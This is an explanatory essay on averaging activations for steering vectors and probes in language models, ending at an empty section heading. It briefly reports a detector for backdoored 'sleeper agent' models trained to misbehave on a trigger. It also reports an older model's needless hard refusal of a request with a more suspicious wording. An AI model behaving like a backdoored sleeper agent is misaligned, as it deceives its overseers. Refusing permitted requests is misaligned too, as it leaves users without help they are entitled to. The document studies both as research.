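# What is lost when representations of good behavior are averaged

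## What does it mean to average a behavior inside a language model?

Researchers often summarize a behavior of a large language model as an average. They gather many texts in which the model shows the behavior, such as declining to help with something harmful, record the numbers the model computes internally while processing each text, and take the mean. They can then use the mean to push the model toward the behavior or to recognize it. The practice belongs to interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, and has spread since 2023 as a way to control a model with little compute and no retraining. Averaging treats the behavior as one thing, but a value like harmlessness covers several kinds of conduct, and their mean may not correspond to any of them.

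### Activations and directions

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model computes a vector of numbers for each token position, called an activation. In GPT-2-XL, a small model by current standards, an activation has 1,600 numbers, so it is a point in a 1,600-dimensional space.

Nearly all current language models are transformers. Each transformer layer adds its results to a running vector at each token position, called the residual stream. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, describes the activation after a given layer as the token's starting vector plus the sum of everything the layers have added so far. A researcher can therefore add a vector too, and the later layers will process the total as usual.

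Researchers mostly compare two vectors using cosine similarity, which measures how closely their directions match, regardless of their lengths. It is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

Directions matter because of an idea that underlies most of this work, the linear representation hypothesis: the claim that models encode concepts as directions in activation space. Its best-known ancestor is a finding about word vectors from 2013, that "king" minus "queen" gives roughly the same vector as "man" minus "woman". *Do You CARE to Generalize?* (2026) gives the modern picture as a formula:

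h = b + α₁v₁ + α₂v₂ + … + αₖvₖ

Here h is an activation, b is a constant, each v is the direction of a concept, and each α is the strength of that concept in the text. We can estimate a concept's strength by projecting h onto its direction, which means multiplying the two vectors number by number and adding the products.

Researchers have not settled how far to trust this picture. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, counted two new papers using the term in 2022 and 447 in 2025, many of which assume the hypothesis to justify their methods. The strong version, that every concept is a direction, has counterexamples, such as models that arrange the days of the week in a circle. Lee and colleagues object that the weak version, that some concepts are directions, is almost impossible to refute, since a defender can always reply that a failed case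 was not among the "some". They want each claim tied to a particular model, layer, concept and dataset. By that standard, we can infer little about how a model encodes harmlessness from good evidence that it encodes sentiment as a direction.

### Making a mean-difference vector

Suppose someone tells a chatbot that the neighbor's dog barks all night and asks what to put in its food to keep it quiet. The chatbot might give a hard refusal, saying only "I can't help with that." Or it might give a safe redirection, declining to name anything to feed the dog but suggesting safe alternatives, such as keeping a log of the noise, talking to the owner and calling the city's noise line. A chatbot with poor safeguards might name a sedative. Someone building a vector for harmlessness would naturally group the refusal and the redirection together as harmless and label the sedative answer harmful.

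The construction starts with two large piles of requests and replies. In *Training-Free Task Vectors for LLM Behavioral Control*, Perin, Boscaini and colleagues (2026) fill one pile using prompts that induce a trait and the other using prompts that suppress it. The model completes all the prompts, and a second language model discards completions that are incoherent or don't match the intended behavior.

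Next the researcher runs every text through the model and records the activation at one layer and one token position. At the last token of the dog owner's request, the activation is the same whether a refusal or a redirection follows, because the model has read the same text. The activations can differ only once the reply has begun, so some researchers use a particular token of the reply, and others average over all its tokens, as Chen, Vyas and colleagues (2026) do in *Steering Vectors as a Training Signal in LLM Post-Training*. The layer is usually near the middle of the model, where steering tends to work best.

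The remaining steps are arithmetic. The mean of a set of activations is its centroid. Take the centroid ā of the examples that show the behavior, take the centroid b̄ of the examples that lack it, and subtract:

v = ā − b̄ = (1/n) Σ aᵢ − (1/m) Σ bⱼ

where the aᵢ are the n activations in one pile and the bⱼ are the m activations in the other. The result is the mean-difference vector. To steer the model, that is, to change its behavior as it runs, one adds a multiple of v to the activation at the chosen layer:

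h' = h + αv

A positive α moves the activation toward the behavior, and a negative α moves it away. A larger α has a stronger effect, but Chen and colleagues warn that it also lengthens the activation and can move it outside the region later layers learned to handle.

The meaning of v depends on which replies are in each pile. If one pile contains both refusals and redirections and the other contains compliant replies, v points from compliance toward some blend of refusing and redirecting. The same method gives a vector from refusing toward redirecting when the two piles are refusals and redirections.

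In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) subtracted the activations for the prompt "Hate" from those for "Love" and added the difference to a running model. One pair of prompts was enough to steer the model's output. With a similar vector for weddings, more than 90 percent of GPT-2-XL's completions mentioned the topic at the best layer, against about 2 percent without steering. But one pair is a noisy sample, and in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) averaged over hundreds of pairs. The two prompts in each pair were the same multiple-choice question, ending in different answer letters. In the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, their vector for corrigibility (a model's willingness to let people correct or change it) raised the average probability of the corrigible answer from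 0.57 to 0.83. Their sycophancy vector had no useful effect in the same test, where the score went from 0.63 to 0.60.

*Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) describes other early methods. Inference-Time Intervention took mean differences inside individual attention heads, the components that move information between token positions. Representation Engineering replaced the mean with the first principal component, the line along which the differences vary most. In 2024 Arditi and colleagues applied the mean-difference method to refusal and found a single direction that steers a model toward or away from refusing. Barez and colleagues caution that a direction that works may not be the only representation of refusal in the model, or a complete one.

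### A direction, a destination, a reference point

Steering with h' = h + αv uses the average as a direction. It adds the same vector to every activation, wherever that activation started. Only the difference between the centroids is used, so it does no harm if ā lies where no real activation falls. Steering this way is a problem when different examples need to move in different directions. A model about to name a sedative might need one push to refuse and another to redirect, but v supplies the same push for both.

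An average can also be a destination. Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*, contrast pushing an activation with setting it. Writing u for v scaled to length 1, they replace x by

x' = x + ⟨u, ā − x⟩u

where the angle brackets stand for the projection described above. An activation far from ā along u moves a long way and a nearby one hardly moves, and all of them finish level with ā. Applying the rule a second time changes nothing.

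Other papers use variants of this idea. The method in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) moves only the activations on the wrong side of a boundary, and sets its target from the mean and spread of the good examples. The method in *Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory* (2026) steers toward the center of a chosen cluster and stops once the activation belongs to it. All of these methods depend heavily on where the average lies. If ā lies in a gap between refusals and redirections, steering to it puts the model in a state that rarely occurs during real replies. The rule of Ogasawara and colleagues can have this problem only along u, because it leaves the rest of the activation unchanged.

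Used as a reference point, an average moves nothing. It belongs to a probe, a simple classifier that reads a property off a model's activations. A prototype probe stores one representative point for each class, commonly the centroid, and assigns a new activation to the class whose point is nearest. With two classes and ordinary straight-line distance, this comes to the same thing as projecting onto the mean-difference vector, because h is nearer to ā than to b̄ exactly when

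⟨h, ā − b̄⟩ > (‖ā‖² − ‖b̄‖²)/2

where the double bars denote length. So the vector that steers can also detect.

Detectors of this sort can be very good. Barez and colleagues describe one from 2024 for "sleeper agents", models that researchers had trained to misbehave when a trigger appeared in the prompt. Its direction was the difference between two means, which could come from yes and no answers to a question as generic as whether the model was doing something dangerous. It separated triggered from untriggered prompts with a score above 99 percent, where guessing would score 50.

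Chrabąszcz, Szatkowski and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient LLM Moderation with Multi-Layer Latent Prototypes*, store one centroid for safe prompts and one for harmful prompts at each layer. They measure how far a new prompt's activations are from each centroid, adjusting for how widely activations spread in each direction, then combine the results across layers. On eight datasets, their best version averaged 90.2 on F1, a measure that penalizes both missed harms and false alarms. The strongest dedicated moderation model they tested averaged 88.9.

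A probe can achieve results like these even when a centroid lies in an empty region. It labels a harmless reply correctly as long as the reply is closer to the harmless centroid than to the harmful one, even if it is far from both. It mislabels replies that are closer to the other class's centroid. In the dog example, a redirection might give several helpful paragraphs about barking and sleep, much as a compliant reply would, while the typical refusal is one line. If length and helpfulness strongly affect the activations, the probe could label the redirection harmful.

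### What averaging cancels

Averages are appealing partly because they require little data and computation. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) builds its vectors from 50 positive and 50 negative samples. Panickssery and colleagues produced a vector in less than five minutes on one graphics processor, because the method runs examples through the model without training it. Fine-tuning the same model on 1,000 examples took them ten minutes on two processors. According to *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* (2026), the mean difference is also the most common choice of steering vector because it works well.

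The other attraction is that averaging removes clutter. Putting the formula for h into the formula for v shows how. The constant b disappears, and what remains is

v = Σⱼ (average αⱼ in the first pile − average αⱼ in the second pile) vⱼ

Subtracting one pile's average from the other's leaves each concept in proportion to the difference between its average strengths in the two piles. If both piles contain the same requests about dogs, the dog-related directions have equal averages and cancel out.

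In the experiments of Panickssery and colleagues, the answer letters affected the activations so strongly that one could always tell whether an activation came from an "A" or a "B". When the letters are assigned at random, so that "A" marks the target behavior about half the time, they affect the average with the behavior and the average without it equally, and subtracting one from the other removes their effect.

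This depends on the examples being balanced across topics. In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) built a dataset in which about 90 percent of the examples came from one cluster of topics. When they subtracted the mean of all the concepts' centroids from each concept's centroid, the resulting vector had a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the topic direction, so it mostly represented topic. Its steering score fell from 0.565 to 0.306, and removing the topic component raised it to 0.583.

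Averaging may also cancel variation that belongs to the behavior, because the formula treats every concept the same way, whether or not it is clutter. Suppose a direction for "offers a safe alternative" has strength 0 in hard refusals, 1 in redirections and 0 in compliant replies. If the harmless pile is half refusals and half redirections, v contains that direction at strength one half, which is right for neither kind of reply. If the refusals were at −1 instead, the direction would vanish from v, just as the topic of dogs does.

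The length of v gives a rough idea of how much has canceled. When the examples come in pairs, v is the mean of the differences within pairs, so it can't be longer than their average length. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) relates the shortfall to how much the differences disagree in direction. A short v therefore shows that the examples pull in different directions, but not whether they disagree about dogs or about what a good reply looks like.

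*Curveball Steering* (2026) provides more direct evidence by looking at individual shifts before they are averaged. For corrigibility, it computes a separate steering shift for each example and compares it with the overall mean-difference direction. The cosine similarities are multimodal, meaning that they cluster around several values. The method works in curved coordinates, which may cause some of the clustering. If the clusters are real, the mean-difference vector is a compromise among several ways of moving a model toward the same behavior.

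## When does an average fall between groups, and what does it lose?

If the good examples form several groups, their centroid depends on where each group lies and what fraction of the examples it contains. The centroid can therefore land on one group, between groups, or on the examples it was supposed to differ from. Simple two-dimensional cases show when each happens.

### The average of a mixture

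Say that group j has centroid mⱼ and makes up a share pⱼ of the good examples, so that the shares add up to 1. The activations in a group add up to the group's size times its centroid. Adding these totals and dividing by the size of the whole pile gives

ā = Σⱼ pⱼmⱼ

Call the examples that lack the behavior neutral. Since the shares add up to 1, their centroid b̄ equals Σⱼ pⱼb̄, and subtracting it from ā gives

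v = ā − b̄ = Σⱼ pⱼ(mⱼ − b̄) = Σⱼ pⱼdⱼ

Each dⱼ is the mean-difference vector a researcher would get from group j alone. The vector for all the groups combined is the sum of these vectors, each weighted by its group's share.

Each group's share of the average depends on the dataset, so two researchers studying the same model can get different vectors for "harmlessness" just because one collected more refusals.

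Neutral examples can form groups too, in which case the grouping may do no harm. Suppose requests about dogs and requests about taxes sit far apart, with neutral replies at (0,0) and (0,10) and good replies at (4,0) and (4,10). The centroid of the good replies is (4,5), where there are no replies. But the mean-difference vector v is (4,0), which is exactly the right push for both topics. The vector goes wrong when the difference between neutral and good replies varies from group to group.

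*Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering* (Abdullaev, Wong and colleagues, 2026) expresses the same condition using optimal transport, the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another with as little total movement as possible. If both piles are bell-shaped with the same spread and orientation, shifting every point by v moves one onto the other with the least total movement, so mean-difference steering is the best possible method by this measure. If either pile is a mixture of several clusters, a single shift generally can't turn one pile into the other.

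### Two equal groups

Put the neutral activations at (0,0), and let half of the good examples lie around (4,0) and half around (0,4). We can think of the first group as refusals, the second as redirections and the neutral examples as compliant replies, though the positions are invented. The formula gives

v = ½(4,0) + ½(0,4) = (2,2)

Adding v to a neutral activation moves it to (2,2), which is 2.8 units from the refusals, from the redirections and from where it started.

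Whether (2,2) is empty depends on how spread out the groups are. Suppose each group is a round, bell-shaped cloud with standard deviation σ in every direction. Two such clouds of equal size have separate peaks only if their centroids are more than 2σ apart, and here they are 5.7 apart. With σ = 1, the density of examples at (2,2) is about 4 percent of the density at the center of either group. With σ = 2, it is 72 percent. With σ = 3, the clouds merge into one that is densest at (2,2), so a value can cover two behaviors and still have a typical average.

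In high dimensions, activations almost never fall near the exact center of even a single group. In a round cloud with σ = 1 and 1,600 dimensions, for example, nearly every activation is about 40 units from the centroid. It is therefore more useful to check whether a point falls between two groups along the line joining them. Adding v doesn't change an activation's variation in the other directions, so a steered activation can be ordinary in almost every respect and still fall in the gap on that line.

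A prototype probe labels the centers of all three groups correctly in this case. Its stored points are (2,2) and (0,0), and it labels an activation (x, y) as good when x + y is greater than 2. The sum is 4 at the center of each good group and 0 at the center of the neutral one. But pooling the good groups causes more errors away from the centers. With σ = 1, the probe misses about 8 percent of each good group, while a probe built to separate just one of them from the neutral examples would miss about 2 percent of that group.

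If steering by (2,2) has too little effect, someone may double the strength. This moves a neutral activation to (4,4), which matches a refusal in the first coordinate and a redirection in the second. The model might then show both behaviors if later layers use the two coordinates separately, or neither if those layers respond only to combinations that occur in real replies. The outcome depends on what the later layers compute, so we can't determine it from the geometry alone.

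The closest evidence comes from experiments on steering toward two traits at once, since adding (4,0) and (0,4) also gives (4,4). In *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026) built mean-difference vectors for 36 writing traits, such as a formal tone or the use of emojis. In one method, they scaled each vector to length 1, averaged them and multiplied the result by twice the typical length of a steering vector. For two traits, this amounts to adding both at typical strength. A language model judge scored the two traits at 63 and 50 out of 100 at the better of two layers in a Qwen model, and at 56 and 43 in a Llama model. The text stayed coherent and showed both traits, but often one dominated, and on average the traits scored 20 to 23 points lower than when steered alone.

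With four traits, most of the methods Subbiah and colleagues tried produced little or no sign of them. In the method just described, this was partly because they kept the overall strength fixed, so each vector had half the strength it had with two traits.

Other attempts worked less well. In *Extending Activation Steering to Broad Skills and Multiple Behaviours* (2024), vectors for individual behaviors worked separately, but a single vector that combined them had a substantial effect on only one behavior, myopia (a preference for short-term rewards). Injecting the vectors at different places in the model steered two behaviors reliably. Subbiah and colleagues also tried separate layers, but the resulting text was often incoherent.

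Radevski, Gashteovski and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens*, trained a vector that means "and" and put it between the vectors for two behaviors in the model's input. It worked even for pairs of behaviors not used in its training, and they found it essential for those pairs. Their vectors enter at the input rather than at a middle layer, but the result suggests that combining two behaviors may take more than adding their vectors.

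Formality and emoji use are also easier to combine than refusing and redirecting. A reply can be formal and full of emojis, but a hard refusal by definition offers nothing else, so it can't also be a safe redirection. At (4,4) the model would have to pick one, produce some hybrid or break down.

### A majority and a minority

Now keep the groups where they are, but let 90 percent of the good examples be refusals and 10 percent redirections. The mean-difference vector becomes

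v = 0.9(4,0) + 0.1(0,4) = (3.6, 0.4)

The vector v has a cosine similarity of 0.99 with the refusals' own vector and 0.4/√(3.6² + 0.4²), or 0.11, with the redirections' vector. Steering by v works well for producing refusals, since it moves a neutral activation almost to the center of that group. Increasing the strength won't produce a redirection, because giving an activation the redirections' 4 units of the second coordinate requires multiplying v by 10, which also moves the activation 36 units toward refusing.

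The probe now fails as well. A typical redirection at (0,4) is 5.1 units from the stored point (3.6, 0.4) but only 4 units from the neutral point, so the probe labels it neutral. If the groups are tight, the probe labels every refusal correctly but misses every redirection. Accuracy alone doesn't reveal this failure, because it is still 95 percent on a test set with the same shares and as many neutral examples as good ones.

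We can also work out how small a group has to be before this happens. If redirections make up a share s of the good pile, the centroid is (4 − 4s, 4s), and the point (0,4) is nearer to it than to the origin only when

2s² − 4s + 1 < 0

which holds for shares between 29 and 100 percent. With these positions, then, the probe misses the center of the smaller group whenever its share is below 29 percent. The figure would change if the groups lay closer together or at different distances from the neutral examples.

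This failure comes from the way the probe uses averages. The rule "x + y is greater than 2" is also linear, and it still labels all three centers correctly whatever the shares. A researcher could recover this rule by giving the two groups equal weight, but would have no reason to do so without knowing about the groups.

Not every minority of examples should get more weight. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026) describes a concept for which, in one model, two of the five example pairs were outliers at nearly every layer. Including them diluted the direction, and the text became incoherent before it fully expressed the concept. A vector built without them did better in 67 percent of comparisons at the same layer and strength, though the benefit of such filtering varied greatly between models. Someone has to read the examples to tell whether a minority is a rare form of good behavior or bad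 data.

### Groups that cancel

Put the two groups on opposite sides of the neutral examples, at (4,0) and (−4,0), and make them equal in size again. Then

v = ½(4,0) + ½(−4,0) = (0,0)

Steering by v has no effect at any strength. The probe fails too, because its two stored points are identical, so every activation is equally far from both. The activations still contain plenty of information about the behavior. A rule that checks whether x is more than 2 units from zero in either direction labels all the centers correctly, and so would a probe with one stored point for each good group.

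In practice, v would not be exactly zero, which makes the problem harder to notice. With 100 examples in each pile, 1,600 dimensions and a standard deviation of 1 in each dimension, sampling error alone gives v a length of about 5.7. That is longer than the 4 units between either group and the neutral examples, but v would point in a random direction. Matching each good example with a neutral one on the same topic reduces the error, and so does collecting more examples. A researcher could detect the problem by building the vector again from fresh examples, since the two versions would point in very different directions.

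### Many directions at once

Exact opposition is an extreme case, and a value such as harmlessness may cover more than two kinds of behavior. So take K groups with equal shares, and let each group's difference vector dⱼ have length 1. Suppose also that every pair of these vectors has the same cosine similarity, c. Their mean is

v = (1/K)(d₁ + d₂ + … )

with K terms in the sum. Projecting v onto any one of the vectors picks up 1 from that vector itself and c from each of the K − 1 others:

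⟨v, dⱼ⟩ = (1 + (K − 1)c)/K

The squared length of v is the average of these K projections. They are all equal, so it comes to the same number:

‖v‖² = (1 + (K − 1)c)/K

Cosine similarity is the projection divided by the two lengths. Since dⱼ has length 1, this is ‖v‖²/‖v‖, or simply ‖v‖:

cos(v, dⱼ) = √((1 + (K − 1)c)/K)

| Number of groups | c = 0 | c = 0.2 | c = 0.5 | c = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
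| 2 | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| 5 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.92 |
| 11 | 0.30 | 0.52 | 0.74 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.46 | 0.71 | 0.90 |

When eleven groups have vectors at right angles to one another, the mean has a cosine similarity of 0.30 with each. If the vectors are partly aligned, with a cosine similarity of c = 0.5 between each pair, the figure is 0.74. As the number of groups grows, the figure falls toward zero for vectors at right angles but levels off at √c for partly aligned ones. Averaging partly aligned vectors therefore keeps much of each, however many there are.

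The difference between 0.30 and 0.74 matters a good deal for steering. When c = 0, moving an activation 1 unit along one group's direction takes a push of 1/0.30, or 3.3 units, along v. Most of that movement is sideways, along the ten other directions. When c = 0.5, it takes a push of only 1.35 units, with 0.9 units of sideways movement. Researchers have to measure whether the directions for different kinds of refusal are closer to the first case or the second.

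Measurements for other traits include both positive and negative values of c. *ORBIT* (2026) finds that, at one layer of a model, the vectors for a concise and an expert tone have a cosine similarity of −0.45, while those for a casual and an empathetic tone have a cosine similarity of 0.46. If the vectors in each pair had equal lengths and shares, the formula would give their mean a cosine similarity of 0.52 with each member of the first pair and 0.85 with each member of the second. The first pair would lose a lot to cancellation, but far from everything.

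Negative values of c cause more cancellation as groups are added. The expression under the square root reaches zero at c = −1/(K − 1). Two directions therefore cancel completely only if they are exactly opposite (c = −1), but eleven can cancel completely when each is only slightly opposed to all the others (c = −0.1).

The formula also assumes that the difference vectors have equal lengths, which is rarely true of real vectors. A group's weight in the average is its share of the examples multiplied by the length of its difference vector, so a small group far from the neutral examples can outweigh a large one close to them. *ORBIT* reports that the lengths of trait vectors vary considerably between layers and that different traits have the longest vector at different layers. The same mixture of examples may therefore give a vector dominated by one behavior at one layer and by another a few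 layers later.

### Equal means defeat linear probes

Canceling groups are a problem for other probes too, not just the prototype probe. In *LEACE* (2023), Belrose and colleagues proved that if the class means are equal, no linear probe can beat a constant guess on any convex loss, and that the converse also holds. A linear probe multiplies the activation by fixed weights and adds a constant, while a constant guess gives the same prediction for every activation. A loss is convex if the penalty for the average of two predictions is never greater than the average of their penalties. Squared error and cross-entropy, the penalty most classifiers are trained to minimize, are both convex.

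If the classes have the same centroid, no linear probe can do better than the best constant guess. Because the loss is convex, the probe's average loss on a class is at least the loss it would have if it gave its average prediction for every member. Because the probe is linear, that average prediction is its prediction at the class's centroid. This prediction is the same for every class when the centroids coincide, so the probe's average loss is at least that of a constant guess.

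Belrose and colleagues prove the converse using cross-entropy loss. They assume that the best constant guess can't be improved, which means the loss is at its minimum and its slope with respect to every weight is zero. They then show that the slopes are all zero only if the class means are equal. So when the means differ, some small change to the weights lowers the loss.

Suppose the good examples in the canceling groups are labeled 1 and the neutral examples 0, with equal numbers of each, and loss is measured as squared error. A linear probe that always predicts 0.5 has a loss of 0.25. If the probe is tilted to predict 1 at (4,0), 0.5 at the origin and 0 at (−4,0), the loss falls from 0.25 to 0 on the right-hand group but rises from 0.25 to 1 on the left-hand group. The overall loss rises to 0.375, because any tilt toward one group adds more loss on the other than it removes from the first.

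The theorem is about loss, and a probe with poor loss can still have decent accuracy. In the same example, labeling everything with x above 2 "good" correctly classifies the whole right-hand group and all the neutral examples, for an accuracy of 75 percent. Accuracy can be higher when the groups are unequal in size. If 80 percent of the good examples are at (1,0) and 20 percent at (−4,0), their mean is still (0,0), but a cutoff at x = 0.5 gives 90 percent accuracy.

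*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes a related point about AUROC, the probability that a random good example scores higher than a random neutral one. Some linear scores can have an AUROC above chance even when the two groups have equal means. In the lopsided example, x has an AUROC of 0.8. But a linear probe fully trained in the usual way, on a loss like cross-entropy, would not find this score, because by the theorem it minimizes its loss by outputting a constant. The paper adds that nonlinear probes may recover the information the linear probe misses.

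They also show that equal overall means can hide differences within subgroups. They used LEACE to edit image models' vectors so that their mean was the same whether a sensitive attribute was present or absent. In all four models they tested on celebrity photographs, the attribute was still detectable among images that shared a second label. In chest X-rays, they could tell which patients had a chest tube among those with the same diagnosis. These vectors represent images, and the researchers made the means equal on purpose, but the arithmetic is the same for text.

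The theorem came out of work on erasing concepts, for example to stop a classifier from using gender. After the means for men and women were equalized in vectors from BERT, an older language model, linear classifiers trained on those vectors could only guess at gender. The accuracy of a classifier that predicted people's professions from the same vectors fell only from 79.3 to 77.3 percent.

But erasing everything linear probes can use may still leave the concept in place, as the two equal groups at (4,0) and (0,4) show. Removing everything along the direction of v leaves the neutral examples at (0,0) and moves the groups to (2,−2) and (−2,2). The two groups together now have the same mean as the neutral examples, so a linear probe can't separate the combined groups from the neutral examples. Each group is still 2.8 units from the neutral examples, on opposite sides, so removing the average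 has turned the first case into the third.

### Why the mean difference can still be the safest choice

However, in a blog post for EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, Belrose made a good case that the mean difference is the best direction for editing a concept when one wants protection against the worst case.

The argument begins with imperfect labels. A researcher may label sentences as true or false, for instance, while the model tracks something slightly different, such as what most people believe. Suppose the model reads its own concept off an activation x with a linear score

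η(x) = ⟨β, x⟩ + constant

where β is a vector of weights that the researcher doesn't know. The main assumption is modest: this score, used as a predictor of the researcher's labels, has a lower loss than a constant guess. For the usual convex losses, Belrose proves that β must then have a positive projection onto v. Conversely, any β with a positive projection onto v will meet the assumption once it is suitably rescaled and shifted. So the researcher knows which side of v the model's weights are on, and nothing more.

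Adding a vector u of length 1 to the activation changes the score by ⟨β, u⟩. This change is positive for every β the assumption allows if u points along the mean difference v, but in any other direction some allowed β makes it negative. Suppose v = (2,2) and the researcher steers along (1,0), hoping to be more precise. The weights β = (−1,2) are allowed because their projection onto v is positive, yet a step along (1,0) then lowers the score by 1, while a step of the same length along v raises it by 0.7. Making the unfavorable part of β larger can make the drop in the score from steering along (1,0) arbitrarily large. A later EleutherAI post extends the argument to erasing concepts.

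Belrose's argument explains why practitioners had found such a simple vector hard to improve on. But it guarantees only that the score moves in the right direction, possibly by a tiny amount, so it is compatible with all the failures in the three cases. In the 90–10 mixture, for example, adding v raises a redirection score with β = (0,1) by 0.4, when it needs to rise by 4. The argument also has no bearing on whether the steered activation ends up near real ones.

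The guarantee does not hold when a group's score fails the assumption. If 90 percent of the good examples are at (4,0) and 10 percent are at (−4,2), then v is (3.2, 0.2). A score that uses the minority's own direction, β = (−4,2), has a negative projection onto v, so it predicts the pooled label worse than a constant guess does. Steering by v then pushes activations away from the minority behavior. If the groups cancel completely, v is zero and no linear score meets the assumption.

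The argument is thus strongest when the model has a single linear score for the whole value and the labels are merely noisy. If the model has a separate score for each behavior, which is the assumption behind the worry about averaging, the mean difference can be safe for the pooled label and still work badly for one of the behaviors. Belrose also points out that the theory doesn't explain why mean differences are unusually reliable for reading concepts when the test data differ from the training data.

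### What word vectors lost and kept

Researchers met the same problem years earlier when representing words. The usual method gave each word one vector, based on the average of all the contexts it appeared in, although many words have several meanings. *Multi-Prototype Vector-Space Models of Word Meaning* (Reisinger and Mooney, 2010) gives the example of "club", which is similar to both "bat" and "association". Those two words are unrelated, so a single vector for "club" can't be properly close to both.

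Reisinger and Mooney sorted each word's contexts into clusters and stored one average per cluster. They tested these vectors on 353 word pairs that people had rated for similarity. Using Wikipedia text and one common way of weighting context words, the correlation with people's ratings was 0.53 with one vector per word, 0.69 with five and 0.76 with twenty. They also showed people a word in a sentence and had them choose between near-synonyms proposed by the single-vector and multi-vector methods. People had no clear preference when the sentence used the word's most common meaning, but they preferred the multi-vector answers when it used a rarer one, such as "cell" for a room in a prison. The single average mostly reflected the majority meaning, just as (3.6, 0.4) mostly reflects refusals.

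Their results also show the limits of clustering. With another way of weighting the context words, five vectors raised the correlation only from 0.54 to 0.58, and fifty lowered it to 0.52. When there were many clusters, some had few examples, mostly outliers. The clusters often didn't match meanings that people would recognize (one for "position" was about hurricanes), so better scores did not show that the method had found the real senses of a word.

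Arora, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, asked whether the single vector had really lost the separate meanings. Under a simplified model of how text is produced, they proved that a word with two senses gets approximately the vector

v = (f₁/(f₁ + f₂)) v₁ + (f₂/(f₁ + f₂)) v₂

where v₁ and v₂ are the vectors the senses would have if they were separate words, and f₁ and f₂ are the numbers of times they occur. This is the mixture formula again, with frequencies as the shares. To test it, they took pairs of unrelated words, replaced both words in each pair with a single made-up word throughout the text, and trained a vector for it. With ten such pairs, the trained vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.91 with the predicted ones. It was still 0.77 when about 90 percent of the vocabulary had been merged in this way.

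They then recovered the senses from the averages using sparse coding, which approximates each word's vector as a sum of a few directions from a limited shared set. They used about 2,000 directions and allowed up to five per word. For "tie", the method returned directions associated with clothing, sports seasons, drawn matches and electrical wiring, along with a mistaken one about opera singers. In a test with 200 ambiguous words, it picked each word's senses from a list of 20. About 65 percent of its choices were right, and it found 75 percent of the true senses, roughly as well as non-native English speakers did.

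So an average can keep its parts in a recoverable form, but recovering them takes more than one average. The vector (2,2) is the mean of (4,0) and (0,4), of (3,1) and (1,3), and of infinitely many other pairs. Arora and colleagues could choose among the possibilities because they had vectors for a whole vocabulary, and a clothing direction that helps to explain "tie" must also help to explain "trousers" and "blouse". A researcher with a single vector for harmlessness has no such collection to compare it with. Sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations into many features with only a few active at once, apply a similar idea to language models, but they learn from very large numbers of individual, unaveraged activations.

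## Are refusing and redirecting two separate groups inside a model?

A redirection often begins with a refusal. For example, the chatbot declines to name anything to put in the dog's food, then suggests calling the noise line. The invented positions in the last section leave out this overlap, with refusals at (4,0) and redirections at (0,4). If activations work the same way as the chatbot's replies, redirections lie near (4,4), and averaging them with refusals loses much less.

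### How OpenAI trains models to redirect

Safety training used to teach models to either answer a request or refuse it. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) gives an example of how this goes wrong. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 fully answered a neutrally worded question about setting off a fireworks material, but gave a hard refusal when a prompt asked for the same information in slightly more suspicious wording.

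Safe-completion training, OpenAI's replacement for refusal training, is based on whether the reply is safe instead of whether the request is. In the first stage, the model learns from examples of three kinds of reply, none of them a hard refusal. It answers harmless requests in full, gives general guidance without operational detail when a subject is risky, and otherwise refuses with a short reason and constructive alternatives.

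In the second stage, the model writes its own replies and receives a reward for each one:

r = h × s

Here s is a safety score that runs from 0 for a severe violation of OpenAI's policy to 1 for full compliance, with borderline cases in between. The helpfulness score h also runs from 0 to 1. A reply can earn a high h directly, by doing what the user asked, or indirectly, by serving the user's underlying goals with good alternatives or a well-explained refusal.

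In the dog example, using invented scores, naming a sedative might be very helpful to the owner (h = 0.9) but has s = 0, so its reward is 0. A hard refusal has s = 1 but perhaps h = 0.1, for a reward of 0.1. A redirection with s = 1 and h = 0.6 gets 0.6. The hard refusal gets little reward despite being perfectly safe, so the reward favors redirecting whenever a direct answer would be too unsafe.

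Yuan and colleagues compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, which had safe-completion training, on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. GPT-5's share of safe replies was higher by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts (those with both innocent and harmful uses) and by 10 points on malicious ones. On a separate set of 620 prompts related to biological risks, 14.7 percent of GPT-5's unsafe replies were moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7 percent of o3's. On 2,000 prompts about illicit behavior, human reviewers rated 90 percent of GPT-5's replies safe and 85 percent of o3's. They found GPT-5 more helpful in 56 percent of comparisons and o3 in 32 percent.

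GPT-5 and o3 differ in many ways besides safety training, so the researchers also trained two versions of a smaller model that differed only in that respect. The safe-completion version was safer on dual-use prompts and about equally safe on malicious ones. On malicious prompts, its safe replies scored more than one point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale. A hard refusal scores 1 and general safety information scores 2, so the model had clearly moved away from hard refusals. But concrete alternatives and partial answers both score 3, so we can't tell from the average which of them replaced the refusals.

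### What newer models do

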